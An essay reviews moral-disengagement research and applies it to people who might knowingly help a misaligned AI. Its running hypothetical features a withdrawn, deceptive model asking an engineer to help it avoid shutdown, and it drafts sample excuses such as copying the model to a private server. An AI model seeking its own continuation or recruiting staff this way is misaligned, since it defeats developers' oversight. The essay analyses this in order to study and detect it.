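# How moral disengagement lets people help harmful projects, including those of a misaligned AI

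## What moral disengagement is and where the idea came from

Moral disengagement is a term in social psychology for the processes by which a person's moral standards stop restraining a harmful act, though the standards do not change. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura developed the idea from the 1980s onward to explain how people who think of themselves as decent, and mostly behave decently, can take part in cruelty or sell deadly products without much guilt. His book *Moral Disengagement* (2016) is the longest statement of it. In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (2018), a review of the book, Dahl and Waltzer quote his short definition of moral disengagement as "the selective suspension of morality for harmful activities".

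The idea is also relevant to AI safety. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. People might help such a system, and some might do so knowingly. Moral disengagement is one possible explanation of how they could do this and still think well of themselves.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer knows that her company has withdrawn one of its AI models because the model deceived its developers. Before the company shuts it down for good, the model asks her to help it stay in operation. Nobody threatens her or offers her money. She believes, as most people do, that it is wrong to secretly expose others to serious danger.

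If she feels drawn to say yes, she is a sympathizer, meaning someone who knows or strongly suspects that an AI is misaligned and is inclined to help it. If she acts on that inclination, she gives knowing help, which is help from someone who knows or strongly suspects that the AI is misaligned and understands that the act serves it. Even keeping quiet about the request might count as knowing help.

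An engineer whom the model had fooled into thinking the withdrawal was a clerical mistake would not be morally disengaging. She wouldn't know she was breaking her own standards, so she would have no guilt to suppress. In practice, the line between being deceived and disengaging is blurry, because people can deliberately avoid finding things out.

### How people restrain themselves

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, begins with ordinary self-control. Young children behave largely because other people make them. Later they adopt standards of their own, and from then on they regulate themselves in a sequence:

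1. They monitor what they are doing and the conditions in which they are doing it.
2. They judge the conduct against their standards, taking the circumstances into account.
3. They reward or punish themselves, with satisfaction and self-worth on one side and self-condemnation on the other.

The last step does most of its work before anything has happened. People expect to feel guilty, and so they hold back. A self-sanction, in the sense that matters here, is the guilt or self-reproach that a person expects to feel for breaking their own standards. (Bandura also uses the word for the pride that people expect when they live up to them.)

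The engineer goes through the same sequence. She notices that she is about to help a system with a record of deceit, sees that this conflicts with her beliefs about putting others in danger, expects to be ashamed of herself, and refuses. But each step depends on the one before it. If she describes the act to herself as something else, she finds nothing to condemn and feels no shame.

The core of Bandura's theory is that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. This is why two people with the same standards can behave very differently, and why one person can behave differently from one setting to the next. His main example is how armies turn civilians into committed fighters without changing their personalities, aggressive drives or moral standards. The recruits instead come to see killing as the defence of something they value.

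Good moral reasoning therefore offers limited protection. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), Bandura argues that morality depends more on how people react to their own conduct than on detached reasoning, and he treats those reactions as open to social pressure. He had already observed in the 1999 paper that adolescents who differ in delinquency do not necessarily differ in their values, since almost everyone is virtuous in the abstract. An engineer who could write a sensible essay on the dangers of deceptive AI might still agree to help build it.

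Bandura also distinguishes between refraining from harm and doing what is right when it requires personal sacrifice. An engineer who declines the request is refraining from harm. If she also tells her colleagues about it, knowing that some of them will resent her, she is doing what is right at her own expense. Bandura thinks this second kind of moral conduct, like the first, requires people to accept personal responsibility and stay sensitive to the suffering of others. Even if an excuse doesn't persuade her to help the model, it might still keep her silent.

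### Four points of failure and eight mechanisms

In his 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action*, Bandura drew a diagram of four places where this process can break down, which he reprinted in later papers. They are how the person sees the act, who seems responsible for it, what it appears to cause, and how the person regards those who suffer. He assigned eight mechanisms to these places, each a way of switching off self-sanctions.

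| Point of failure | Mechanism | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| How the act looks | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose |
| How the act looks | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harmful act a harmless or respectable name |
| How the act looks | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse, so that it looks minor or even good |
| Who is responsible | Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as the decision of an authority |
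| Who is responsible | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group or a chain of small tasks |
| What it causes | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm |
| Who suffers | Dehumanization | Sees people as lacking human qualities, so that harm to them counts for less |
| Who suffers | Attribution of blame | Holds the victims, or the circumstances, responsible for the harm |

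Bandura considers the first three mechanisms, as a group, the most powerful. Someone who believes a harmful act is noble has a reason to be proud of it and will work to become good at it, whereas someone who says "my manager decided" only escapes blame. On this view, an engineer who thinks she is rescuing something would help more energetically than one who thinks the decision is not hers to make. This seems plausible, but Bandura's 1999 paper reports no experiment that compares all eight mechanisms, so the ranking remains a theoretical claim.

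Outside the laboratory, people tend to use several of the mechanisms at once. One of Bandura's longest examples is Terpil, an American who became an arms dealer after he fell out with the Central Intelligence Agency. He supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. Terpil traded under the bland name Intercontinental Technology and spoke of meeting "consumer needs". He said he never wanted to know what his customers did with the goods. When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms, he compared himself with the employees of Dow Chemical, which had sold napalm, and supposed that they felt no more responsible than he did.

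Terpil is relevant here because he helped while other people did the torturing. He relied on manufacturers, shippers, and officials and agents who arranged licences or false paperwork, and Bandura argues that most of them could see themselves as honestly practising a trade. The engineer would be in roughly that position, one step away from whatever the model went on to do. One important difference is that Amin's torture chambers existed, while the harm from a model that stays in operation is still a prediction, and she could honestly be unsure about it.

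Bandura thinks people change gradually. They begin with acts that cause them mild discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they move on to acts they would once have refused. He cites a prison guard who strapped convicts' legs to the chair in a gas chamber and took part in 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it after he got home, but later the thoughts went away, and in the end it was "just another job". This is one man's recollection in a newspaper, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't test it. Still, it suggests that the engineer's first favour for the model would probably be small.

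### Delinquents, soldiers and the origins of the theory

Much of this was in print well before Bandura. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the American sociologists Sykes and Matza disputed the view of another American sociologist, Albert Cohen, that juvenile delinquents belong to a subculture whose values are the reverse of respectable society's. They thought this fitted the facts badly. If delinquents really believed that crime was right, they should be indignant when arrested, but many seemed to feel guilty or ashamed. Delinquents often admired honest people, and they had rules about whom they could rob, such as "don't steal from friends". Their families, even those that broke the law themselves, usually agreed with everyone else that crime was wrong. Sykes and Matza conceded that the evidence that delinquents felt guilty came mostly from clinicians and from the impressions of people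 who dealt with young offenders.

So why do people break rules they believe in? The answer Sykes and Matza gave is that social rules come with exceptions. Most societies forbid killing but allow it in war, and criminal law accepts pleas such as self-defence and insanity. Delinquents stretch these exceptions further than the law or their neighbours would. Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing so:

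- Denial of responsibility: the act was an accident, or bad parents and a bad neighbourhood caused it.
- Denial of injury: nobody really got hurt, and the stolen car was only "borrowed".
- Denial of the victim: the person deserved it, or is so distant and vague as hardly to exist.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the police are corrupt and teachers have favourites.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: a friend needed help, and friends come before the law.

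They also proposed that these excuses come before the act and make it possible, whereas most writers had treated them as comfort afterwards. They offered this as a hypothesis and described the research behind it as scattered. Adults use such excuses too. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2019) mentions fraud and embezzlement among the kinds of conduct that researchers have explained by them, which makes the idea somewhat more relevant to an engineer in an office.

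The social psychologist Herbert Kelman wrote about mass violence in his 1973 article "Violence without moral restraint". He argued that seeing someone as fully human means including them in the moral compact that governs how people treat one another, and that dehumanization removes them from it. Bandura draws on the article when discussing dehumanization, how soldiers come to reinterpret killing, and how people lose sight of their own part when an organisation divides the work into small pieces.

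Bandura brought these strands together in the 1986 book and applied them to terrorism in a 1990 chapter. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues then turned them into a questionnaire in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996). With the questionnaire, researchers could study a propensity to disengage, which is a lasting readiness to accept such excuses. Process disengagement, by contrast, is the use of an excuse in a particular situation. The engineer might score low on any questionnaire and still use an excuse when faced with the model's request.

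### What Bandura added to Sykes and Matza

Ribeaud and Eisner (2010), in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, found that the two lists broadly match. Denial of injury is almost exactly the same as the distortion of consequences, and denial of responsibility covers both displacement and diffusion. They also found some differences. Moral justification is wider than the appeal to higher loyalties, because it includes any worthy cause, not only a gang or a friend. Advantageous comparison has no counterpart in the older list. Sykes and Matza only imply euphemism, by putting many words such as "borrowing" in quotation marks.

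Ribeaud and Eisner also treat denial of the victim as largely the same as dehumanization plus attribution of blame. This seems to give Sykes and Matza too much credit. They wrote about victims who, in the offender's eyes, deserved it and victims who were out of sight, but not about offenders who regard their victims as less than human. That part of Bandura's scheme draws more on Kelman.

Sykes and Matza explained how an excuse could deflect disapproval, whether it came from other people or from the offender's own conscience. Bandura's larger addition was a theory of how conscience works, in which each of his mechanisms acts on a particular part of it. He also moved the subject from delinquent boys to respectable adults in legitimate enterprises.

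Bandura's eight mechanisms leave out condemnation of the condemners, which an earlier list of such excuses included. The engineer could easily use this excuse. She could tell herself that the company that withdrew the model had been careless or had hidden its own mistakes, and so had no standing to call the model dishonest. Even if the company had done these things, that would have no bearing on whether the model was safe to keep running.

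### Disengagement and conversion

Sykes and Matza's disagreement with Cohen also applies to AI sympathizers. Some may hold a view known as successionism, that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, or at least acceptable. If the engineer sincerely holds this view, and held it before the model contacted her, then helping the model may break none of her standards. Like the delinquent Cohen described, she would have nothing to disengage. Some critics go further and say that many of the people Bandura writes about were morally engaged all along.

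Sykes and Matza's observations offer a rough way to tell someone who has disengaged from a convert. They noted that true believers, such as early Christians or conscientious objectors, respond to punishment with a sense of martyrdom. An engineer who had disengaged would be more likely to feel ashamed when her colleagues found out what she had done. She might respect the colleague who had refused the same request. She might also have balked at helping in ways that put people she knew at risk. Secrecy alone would be weak evidence of disengagement, since a convert may hide what she has done just to keep her job.

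These signs come from observations of American teenagers in the 1950s and may not apply well to a software company. Many real sympathizers would probably be a mixture of the two, using a belief they only half hold as an excuse. But the distinction matters in practice, because a timely reminder of her own standards might stop an engineer who had disengaged, but would do little to stop a convert, whose standards already favour the model.

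## How moral disengagement is measured and what it predicts

Most research on moral disengagement uses questionnaires in which people say how much they agree with a list of excuses. Bandura and colleagues published the best-known one in 1996 after a study of 799 pupils near Rome. Researchers in many countries have since translated it, shortened it or rewritten it for adults, so its strengths and weaknesses affect much of the later evidence.

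### The 1996 questionnaire

The pupils, aged 10 to 15, each read 32 statements, four for each of Bandura's eight mechanisms, and marked on a three-point scale how much they agreed. One statement for moral justification was "It is alright to fight to protect your friends," and one for dehumanization was "Some people deserve to be treated like animals." Other statements concerned insults, lies and thefts. Bandura and colleagues had first tested a larger pool of statements on 815 children and teenagers, then rewritten the ambiguous ones and dropped those that didn't fit with the others for the same mechanism.

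They also collected reports of how the pupils behaved, both from the pupils and from people who knew them. Teachers and mothers rated each child's aggression and helpfulness. Classmates circled the names of three children who fought a lot and three who helped others. Mothers and pupils separately reported the pupils' delinquent acts, including theft, truancy and drug use.

To see whether the eight mechanisms appeared as separate tendencies, the researchers ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of statements that the same people tend to accept. They found only one group, which accounted for 16.2% of the variation in the answers. If the 32 statements had been unrelated, any one factor would have accounted for about 3%. So people differed in their general readiness to accept excuses, but most of the variation was specific to particular statements or was noise.

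Bandura and colleagues reported a Cronbach's alpha of .82 for the total score. Alpha is an estimate of how consistently a set of statements measures something. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least .7. It depends on the number of statements, *k*, and on the average correlation between them, *r*. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) If all the statements vary by about the same amount, the formula is:

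α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

It can be worked backwards to find the average correlation:

*r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × α) = .82 / (32 − 31 × .82) = .82 / 6.58 ≈ .12

The average correlation between statements is low. A pupil who accepted one excuse was only slightly more likely than other pupils to accept any other given excuse. The total score is fairly consistent because it combines 32 weakly correlated statements. With the same average correlation, four statements would have an alpha of only about .36, too low to measure any single mechanism well. If the engineer filled in a similar questionnaire, her total might indicate how readily she accepts excuses in general, but it would be a poor guide to which excuse she would use when the model asked for help.

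### Which excuses went with delinquency

Bandura and colleagues found only one factor, but they also grouped the statements by the four points at which self-control can fail, and compared the pupils' answers in each group with their behaviour.

| Group of mechanisms | Statements | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruing the act (justification, euphemism, comparison) | 12 | .42 | .34 |
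| Blaming or dehumanizing victims | 8 | .39 | .33 |
| Misrepresenting consequences | 4 | .21 | .15 |
| Obscuring responsibility | 8 | .19 | .16 |

They concluded that people find it easiest to hurt others when the act seems worthy and the victim unworthy. This partly supports Bandura's view that the mechanisms that change how an act looks are the most powerful. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* (Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues, 2022) adds some later support. It describes research in which the same group of mechanisms was the best predictor of bullying, both in person and online.

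But the table's ranking can't be applied to adults, let alone to people who might help an AI. Some of the differences come from the lengths of the lists, because a shorter list measures a tendency less reliably, and unreliable measurement pulls correlations towards zero. If we assume that the statements in every group correlate at the average of .12, the standard correction gives about .53 for reconstruing the act, .53 for blaming or dehumanizing victims, .35 for misrepresenting consequences and .26 for obscuring responsibility. The assumption is crude, but under it the correction removes the gap between the top two groups and narrows the gap between them and the third.

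The wording of the statements probably matters as well. Someone who agrees that it is all right to beat up a person who insults your family has more or less approved of an assault. The statements about responsibility mostly concern whether other children deserve blame, such as those who live in bad conditions or whose friends pressure them. A gentle, well-behaved pupil could agree with these out of sympathy. One of the euphemism statements is that it is "not a bad thing" to get high once in a while, and the researchers counted drug use as a delinquent act, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising.

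Excuses about responsibility were also among the excuses the pupils accepted most widely. An excuse that nearly everyone accepts can't do much to distinguish delinquents from other children, but it might still help children in both groups misbehave.

The setting also differs. None of the four statements about displaced responsibility involves an order from someone in charge. An engineer at an AI company has managers, written procedures and many colleagues working on the same system, so she has far more opportunity to shift responsibility than a twelve-year-old in a playground. The people she might harm would mostly be strangers, many of them in the future, so she would have less reason to blame them for provoking her. The mechanisms at the bottom of the table could easily matter more for her.

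In Bandura's account, disengagement works by removing the guilt that people expect to feel. Yet among the older pupils, the correlation between disengagement and expected guilt was only −.18. The direction is right, but on these figures the link most important to the theory is one of the weaker ones. Bandura and colleagues did find that a statistical model with guilt as one of the links between disengagement and delinquency fitted the data well, though they acknowledged that data collected at one time call for caution about cause and effect.

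### Later scales and the number of factors

In 2008 Detert and colleagues published a version with 24 statements and five possible answers to each. They found eight groups of statements, one for each mechanism, and a general tendency underlying all eight. This seems reasonable, since a person could be inclined to make excuses in general and still use some kinds more than others.

The Propensity to Morally Disengage Scale, which appeared in 2012, is even shorter. It has eight statements, was written for adults in any setting, and produces one total score. Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues gave it to 405 employees of various organisations for *The role of propensity to moral disengagement in the prediction of work outcomes* (2025). The average answer was about 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7. Most of these employees said they rejected most of the excuses, so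 the scale mainly measures how firmly people reject them.

The formula for alpha can be applied to all three questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Statements | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandura and colleagues, 1996 (pupils) | 32 | .82 | .12 |
| Detert and colleagues, 2008 | 24 | .87 | .22 |
| Propensity to Morally Disengage Scale (the 405 employees) | 8 | .80 | .33 |

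People's answers to the different statements are much more consistent with one another on the newer scales. This may be partly because five or seven possible answers capture more than three do. The shorter questionnaires may also cover a narrower range of behaviour, which would make the answers more consistent without making the questionnaires better at predicting anything unusual.

Researchers still disagree about how many factors there are. Gómez-Tabares, Acosta-Tobón and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmatory factor analysis of the Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, list earlier studies that found one, three, four or eight. An Australian team found four factors using 22 statements. One Mexican study supported three factors with 16 statements, and another supported eight with all 32. Earlier studies in Colombia found eight factors in some samples and one in another. Concha-Salgado and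 colleagues found one factor in a sample of 528 Chilean adolescents and kept only 10 of the original statements.

Some of this disagreement results from how researchers handle statements that fit badly. If they keep removing them until the remaining statements correlate well with each other, they are likely to end up with one factor and may lose whatever was distinctive about the less common excuses.

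Gómez-Tabares and colleagues compared the four solutions using data from 844 young people whom Colombian courts had sentenced to detention, most often for aggravated robbery or homicide. The participants' average age was almost 18. Each answered all 32 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers used several measures of how closely each solution reproduced the pattern of answers. One was the comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best possible value and anything above .90 is conventionally acceptable.

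| Number of factors | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|
| 1 | .973 |
| 3 | .976 |
| 4 | .977 |
| 8 | .979 |

Eight factors fitted best, even on measures that penalise complexity, but the improvement over one factor was only .006. The result gives some support to Bandura's list, since the statements cluster roughly as he expected, but little reason to report eight separate scores. It also cannot show that the clusters are eight different ways of disengaging morally, because statements may also cluster when they mention similar offences or have similar wording.

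### A lasting trait or something people do

All these questionnaires measure people's propensity to disengage, whereas Bandura's theory is mainly about process disengagement, which happens in a particular situation. The engineer disengages in this sense if she reads the model's request, starts to think of copying the model as "making a backup", and stops feeling uneasy.

Process disengagement explains how an ordinary person could come to do something she would normally condemn, while propensity explains why some people do such things more readily than others. The propensity explanation tends to support the view that the problem is a few bad employees, and a company that accepted it might try to screen job applicants. A company that accepted the process explanation would pay more attention to what it asks its staff to do and how it words the requests.

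Researchers often confuse moral disengagement as a lasting trait, or propensity, with moral disengagement as a process. Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues, who studied propensity, complain that it is hard to tell from earlier work which one a finding concerns. In a statistical model, a process should appear as a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. A lasting trait is more naturally a moderator, which changes how strongly a cause affects different people. Concha-Salgado and colleagues also make this point, treat disengagement as a process, and report that it fully mediates the relationship between low empathy and violent behaviour. But they measured agreement with general excuses, in a survey that each adolescent took once. Their finding is compatible with a process, but it could equally mean that low empathy, disengagement and violent behaviour are fairly stable characteristics that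 tend to occur together.

In 2018, Bandura objected to the idea that moral disengagement is a character trait and that one all-purpose questionnaire could measure it. But he had contributed to the confusion in the 1996 study, where he and his colleagues wrote about "high moral disengagers" and children's proneness to disengage, which both sound like descriptions of character.

Laboratory experiments come closer to the process, because researchers can change the situation, for instance by telling some participants that someone else will take responsibility, and see what people do. However, Bandura and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that the experimenters had not measured whether participants made excuses to themselves, but had inferred it from their behaviour. Questionnaires do record excuses, but they don't link them to a particular act that the excuses make possible. To study process disengagement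 properly, researchers would need to change the situation and then ask people what they were thinking about that specific decision.

### How much the scores predict

People who accept more of these excuses almost certainly behave worse on average. In *Moral disengagement in youth*, Luo and Bussey (2023) combined 157 studies covering 118,501 participants and found a significant association between moral disengagement and transgressive behaviour. The participants were aged 7 to 25, according to Luo's thesis, *Moral disengagement and mental health* (2025). Luo and Bussey also identified 35 correlates of disengagement and suggest that some, such as empathy, parental monitoring and rejection by other children, may affect how readily young people disengage.

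The strength of the association is more informative than the fact that it exists. Concha-Salgado and colleagues report the results of five meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. One of them, *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014), provides the table's figure for people aged 8 to 18. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with variation in the scores.

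| Behaviour | What the analysis combined | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 20 articles | .35 | 12% |
| Aggression | 41 papers | .35 | 12% |
| Aggression, ages 8 to 18 | 27 studies | .27 | 7% |
| Cyberbullying | 38 studies | .34 | 12% |
| Bullying | 47 samples | .31 | 10% |
| Defending a victim of bullying | The same 47 samples | −.11 | 1% |

These analyses probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as six independent confirmations. Estimates also vary somewhat. Romera et al. (2021) report .38 for cyberbullying.

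A correlation of .35 is respectable by the standards of psychology. It means that about 12% of the variation in offending is associated with disengagement scores (.35 × .35 = .12). If both followed a bell curve, about 61% of people with above-average disengagement scores would also be above average in offending, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Even 12% may be too high, because in many studies the same person reports both the excuses and the behaviour. People who are frank about one may be frank about the other. Among the older pupils in the 1996 study, disengagement correlated at .45 with self-reported delinquency (20% of the variance) but only at .27 with delinquency reported by their mothers (7%). Some of this drop must be because mothers don't know everything their children do, so the real figure is likely somewhere in between.

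Disengagement also overlaps with other unpleasant traits. Among the employees whom Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues studied, it correlated at .40 with each of psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents*, a study of young people in Saudi social observation centres, estimated the association between disengagement and delinquency with psychopathic traits held constant. The association was small, with a difference of one standard deviation in disengagement going with a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in delinquency.

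The evidence from workplaces is closer to the engineer's situation. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled studies of employees and found that those who disengaged more were guiltier of misconduct and did less to help their colleagues and organisations beyond what their jobs required. Disengagement added something to the prediction of misconduct even after the researchers took traits such as psychopathy into account. As Bandura's theory predicts, lower expected guilt was one of the links between disengagement and misconduct. (Disengagement also went with more guilt and shame after the misconduct, which raises the question of how well the excuses work.)

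They also found that disengagement was strongly associated with abusive supervisors and with a feeling that the organisation runs on office politics. Ethical leadership and fair treatment were associated with less disengagement, but relatively weakly. If this holds at AI companies, a bad manager would increase the engineer's receptiveness to excuses more than a good one would reduce it.

These findings would not justify using a questionnaire to find sympathizers. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would knowingly help a misaligned AI, and the tenth of staff with the highest scores were three times as likely to do so as staff in general. Then 997 of every 1,000 people in that top tenth would still not do so. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones lead to the same problem, because the behaviour is rare and the prediction is weak.

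Disengagement scores explain about 1% of the variation in whether children defend bullied classmates. An engineer who told her colleagues about the model's request would be doing something similar, because she would be taking a risk for other people. A low score may therefore be a very weak sign that someone would report the model, even if it is a slightly better sign that they would not help it.

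### What a scale for AI sympathizers would need

Researchers have often adapted Bandura's questionnaire to particular settings, reasoning that the same mechanism can take a different form in each. Concha-Salgado and colleagues mention versions for doping in sport, civic duties, work, legal contexts and classroom behaviour. None of these is about AI, and there seems to be no scale for measuring moral disengagement in people who knowingly help a misaligned AI.

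Someone who wanted to build one could follow the procedure from 1996, beginning with several statements for each mechanism. They might look something like this:

| Mechanism | Possible statement |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | It is all right to lie to a safety team to save an AI from deletion. |
| Euphemistic labelling | Copying a withdrawn AI to a private server is just keeping a backup. |
| Advantageous comparison | Hiding an AI's request is trivial compared with what companies hide. |
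| Displacement of responsibility | If an AI tells someone to do a thing, that person is not to blame for it. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Someone who changes one line of code is not responsible for what the AI does later. |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Helping a deceptive AI is harmless as long as nothing has gone wrong yet. |
| Dehumanization | Some people contribute so little that replacing them with AI would be no loss. |
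| Attribution of blame | A company that builds a dangerous AI deserves whatever the AI does to it. |

The wording would need a lot of testing. Respondents would have to understand that the AI really was misaligned, because otherwise someone might agree with a statement only because they doubted there was any danger. Researchers also shouldn't rely on statements as extreme as the one about dehumanization, because nearly everyone would reject them and the answers would show little about how people differ.

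The bigger difficulty is distinguishing disengagement from conviction. A committed successionist, who believes AI should replace humanity, could sincerely agree with half of the statements. Some critics argue that agreement with the statements in existing questionnaires may also be a sincere moral judgement, but the problem is worse for AI because people disagree about the basic values at stake. A scale for sympathizers would therefore need to ask beforehand whether respondents think it is wrong to deceive colleagues, to expose strangers to serious danger, or to let AI replace humanity. Only people who say these things are wrong and then accept excuses for helping to bring them about would count as disengaged.

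Finally, the researchers would have to compare the scores with behaviour. Bandura and colleagues could ask mothers, teachers and classmates what the pupils had done, but there is no comparable record of people who knowingly helped a misaligned AI. The nearest substitute would probably be a simulation in which an AI system with a known history of deception asks the participant for a small favour, such as leaving something out of a report. The result would mean little unless participants believed the danger was real, and it would be hard to convince them of that without deceiving them.

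## Moral justification by a worthy cause

Someone who uses moral justification ties a harmful act to something they value, such as their country, their faith or the protection of the weak. They don't deny what they are doing, but they feel proud of it instead of guilty, and may even come to see refusing as shameful. If the engineer comes to see the model as a creature in need of rescue, she could start to feel morally obliged to help it, and might look for other ways to help without being asked.

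### Sergeant York

Bandura's best-known example is Alvin York, a churchgoer from Tennessee who received the Medal of Honor for fighting in the First World War. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism*, Bandura (1990) writes that York registered as a conscientious objector, but the authorities rejected his repeated appeals. In camp, his battalion commander quoted the Bible to persuade him that a Christian could sometimes fight and kill. York prayed for a long time on a mountainside and decided that he could serve both God and his country as a soldier. Bandura presents York as a dramatic case of the change armies produce in their recruits.

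The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online confirms the outline. York asked for an exemption after receiving his draft notice in June 1917, and joined the army that November after the board refused. His commander, Major George Buxton, argued from Scripture that a Christian could fight in a just war, and York then spent home leave praying and fasting. But Christian History Institute's *Alvin York* mentions that York later denied registering as an objector. He had also refused to sign papers from his pastor that would have strengthened his case. He may have been less opposed to fighting at the start than Bandura supposed.

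It is also unclear whether York silenced his objection to killing. He took his doubts to his commander and then went away to think. After the war he published a diary in which he wrote that God would never be cruel enough to create a storm as terrible as the battle in the Argonne. Later, he criticised American involvement in the war. He would have had less reason to write or speak like this if he had silenced that objection.

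### A survey interrupted by September 11

The main quantitative evidence comes from a survey that McAlister, Bandura and Owen published in 2006. They were partway through telephoning a random national sample of Americans when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, so they could compare answers from before and after. In *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, Reichert reviewed twelve articles and judged this study the most generalisable of those that deal directly with the subject.

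After the attacks, people agreed more with statements that the researchers counted as moral disengagement. Those who agreed more also more strongly supported immediate strikes against suspected terrorist bases and bombing Iraq. Men and people with less education scored higher on moral disengagement.

The researchers concluded that disengagement "completely mediated" the effect of the attacks on support for force. In its simplest form, a mediation analysis divides the effect into two parts:

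*c* = *c*′ + *a* × *b*

Here *c* is the total effect of the attacks on support for strikes, *a* is their effect on disengagement, and *b* is the effect of disengagement on support when the timing of the interview is held constant. *c*′ is the remaining effect of the attacks, by other routes. Complete mediation means that *c*′ is close to zero, so people interviewed after the attacks supported strikes no more than people with the same disengagement score who were interviewed before the attacks.

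How strongly this supports Bandura depends on what the score measured. One of the statements was that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. Agreeing with that already overlaps with support for a particular use of force. If two sets of questions measure nearly the same opinion, *c*′ will be close to zero whatever is happening in people's minds. Reichert adds that the study did not control for other factors that might explain both sets of answers, so it shows a correlation and not a cause.

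Another, simpler explanation for the rise after the attacks is that thousands of people had just died, and someone who carefully weighed the harm of military action might reasonably have accepted more of it than a week earlier. This explains the answers about Iraq less well, because Iraq had not carried out the attacks. But many Americans suspected that it was involved, and they may have seen bombing it as a response to a real threat.

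Eight studies in Reichert's review directly measured the relationship between moral disengagement and support for force, and all eight found a positive association. The studies are not very independent of one another, since McAlister wrote or co-wrote seven of the review's twelve articles. One of his later surveys, in nine countries, found that people who justified an invasion mostly cited self-defence or the defence of others, which many people would regard as good reasons, and less often cited revenge.

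### Are people switching principles off or weighing them?

Dahl and Waltzer raise this problem as a general objection. Most people believe they should keep promises, tell the truth and avoid harming others, and sooner or later these principles conflict. Someone who lies to save a life breaks one principle to follow another. Dahl and Waltzer see this as a normal part of moral thinking, and argue that many of the people Bandura describes as disengaged were making this kind of choice.

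Dahl and Waltzer's best evidence comes from hypothetical dilemmas. People will say that a man may steal a drug to save his wife, or that it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway train. The people answering have done nothing wrong and have no guilt to avoid, so a need to protect their self-respect can't explain their answers. They also seem uneasy with those answers. In Dahl and Waltzer's own research, adolescents and adults who approved of sacrificing one person to save five often said they felt torn.

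They apply this to the 2006 survey, pointing out that McAlister and his colleagues did not consider whether people sincerely thought force could prevent greater suffering. By the survey's logic, a person who approves of the Allied landings in France in 1944 shows a sign of disengagement, as does the pupil who agrees that it is all right to fight to protect friends.

Dahl and Waltzer also argue that the word "disengagement" implies a moral judgment. Bandura applies it to jurors in death penalty cases who say that their duty is to follow the court's instructions. Because Bandura believes that overpopulation is harmful, he also applies it to a German minister who welcomed a rise in the birth rate. In both cases he must first decide that the person is wrong, which can't be settled by psychology. They suggest that "moral misengagement", meaning the wrongful application of moral considerations,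 would be an equally good name.

This part of the criticism seems right, but researchers can reduce the problem by judging each person against that person's own standards, as a scale for AI sympathizers would have to do. Two observers who disagree about whether AI models have rights could then still agree on whether the engineer had broken a rule she would apply to someone else in her position.

Kimhi and Kasher (2017) offer some support for the weighing account. They asked 357 Israelis, split equally among regular combat soldiers, reservists and students, how much force it was right to use against a "most wanted" terrorist. The best predictor of their answers was how far they agreed with the principle of proportionality, which limits the harm an attack may do relative to what it achieves. So people's decisions followed a moral principle they said they held. But agreement with the principle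 was also correlated with political attitudes, religiosity and authoritarian personality. Some people may have favoured tough action first and then adopted whatever view of proportionality allowed it.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai went further in their 2014 book *Virtuous Violence*, arguing that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it feel they ought to. A father who beats a disobedient son, or a family that kills a daughter to restore its honour, thinks that the relationship demands it. Fiske and Rai described these motives without approving of them. Dahl and Waltzer's typical subject feels torn between two principles, but someone like this may feel no conflict, because their morality requires the violence. Like a convert, such a person would have nothing to disengage, and preventing the violence would mean changing what they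 and the people around them consider right.

The case closest to a rescue is that of Paul Hill, a Presbyterian minister who killed a doctor and the doctor's elderly assistant outside an abortion clinic in the United States. He explained that God's law "positively requires us to defend helpless people". Bandura cites him in the 2002 paper as an example of moral justification, but Hill could equally serve as an example for Fiske and Rai. We can't tell from his statement alone whether he overcame a belief that killing is wrong or had never thought that it covered a case like this one. Either way, his case shows how dangerous a sincere wish to protect the helpless can be.

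### What Bandura could say in reply

Bandura replied to Dahl and Waltzer in the same journal. He complained that theories of moral reasoning explain only half of morality, because researchers in that tradition rarely measured what people did. His criticism is fair for the dilemmas, because someone imagining the runaway train knows for certain that five people will die and has nothing to gain from either answer. In real life, people have to estimate the facts, and they often want a particular answer.

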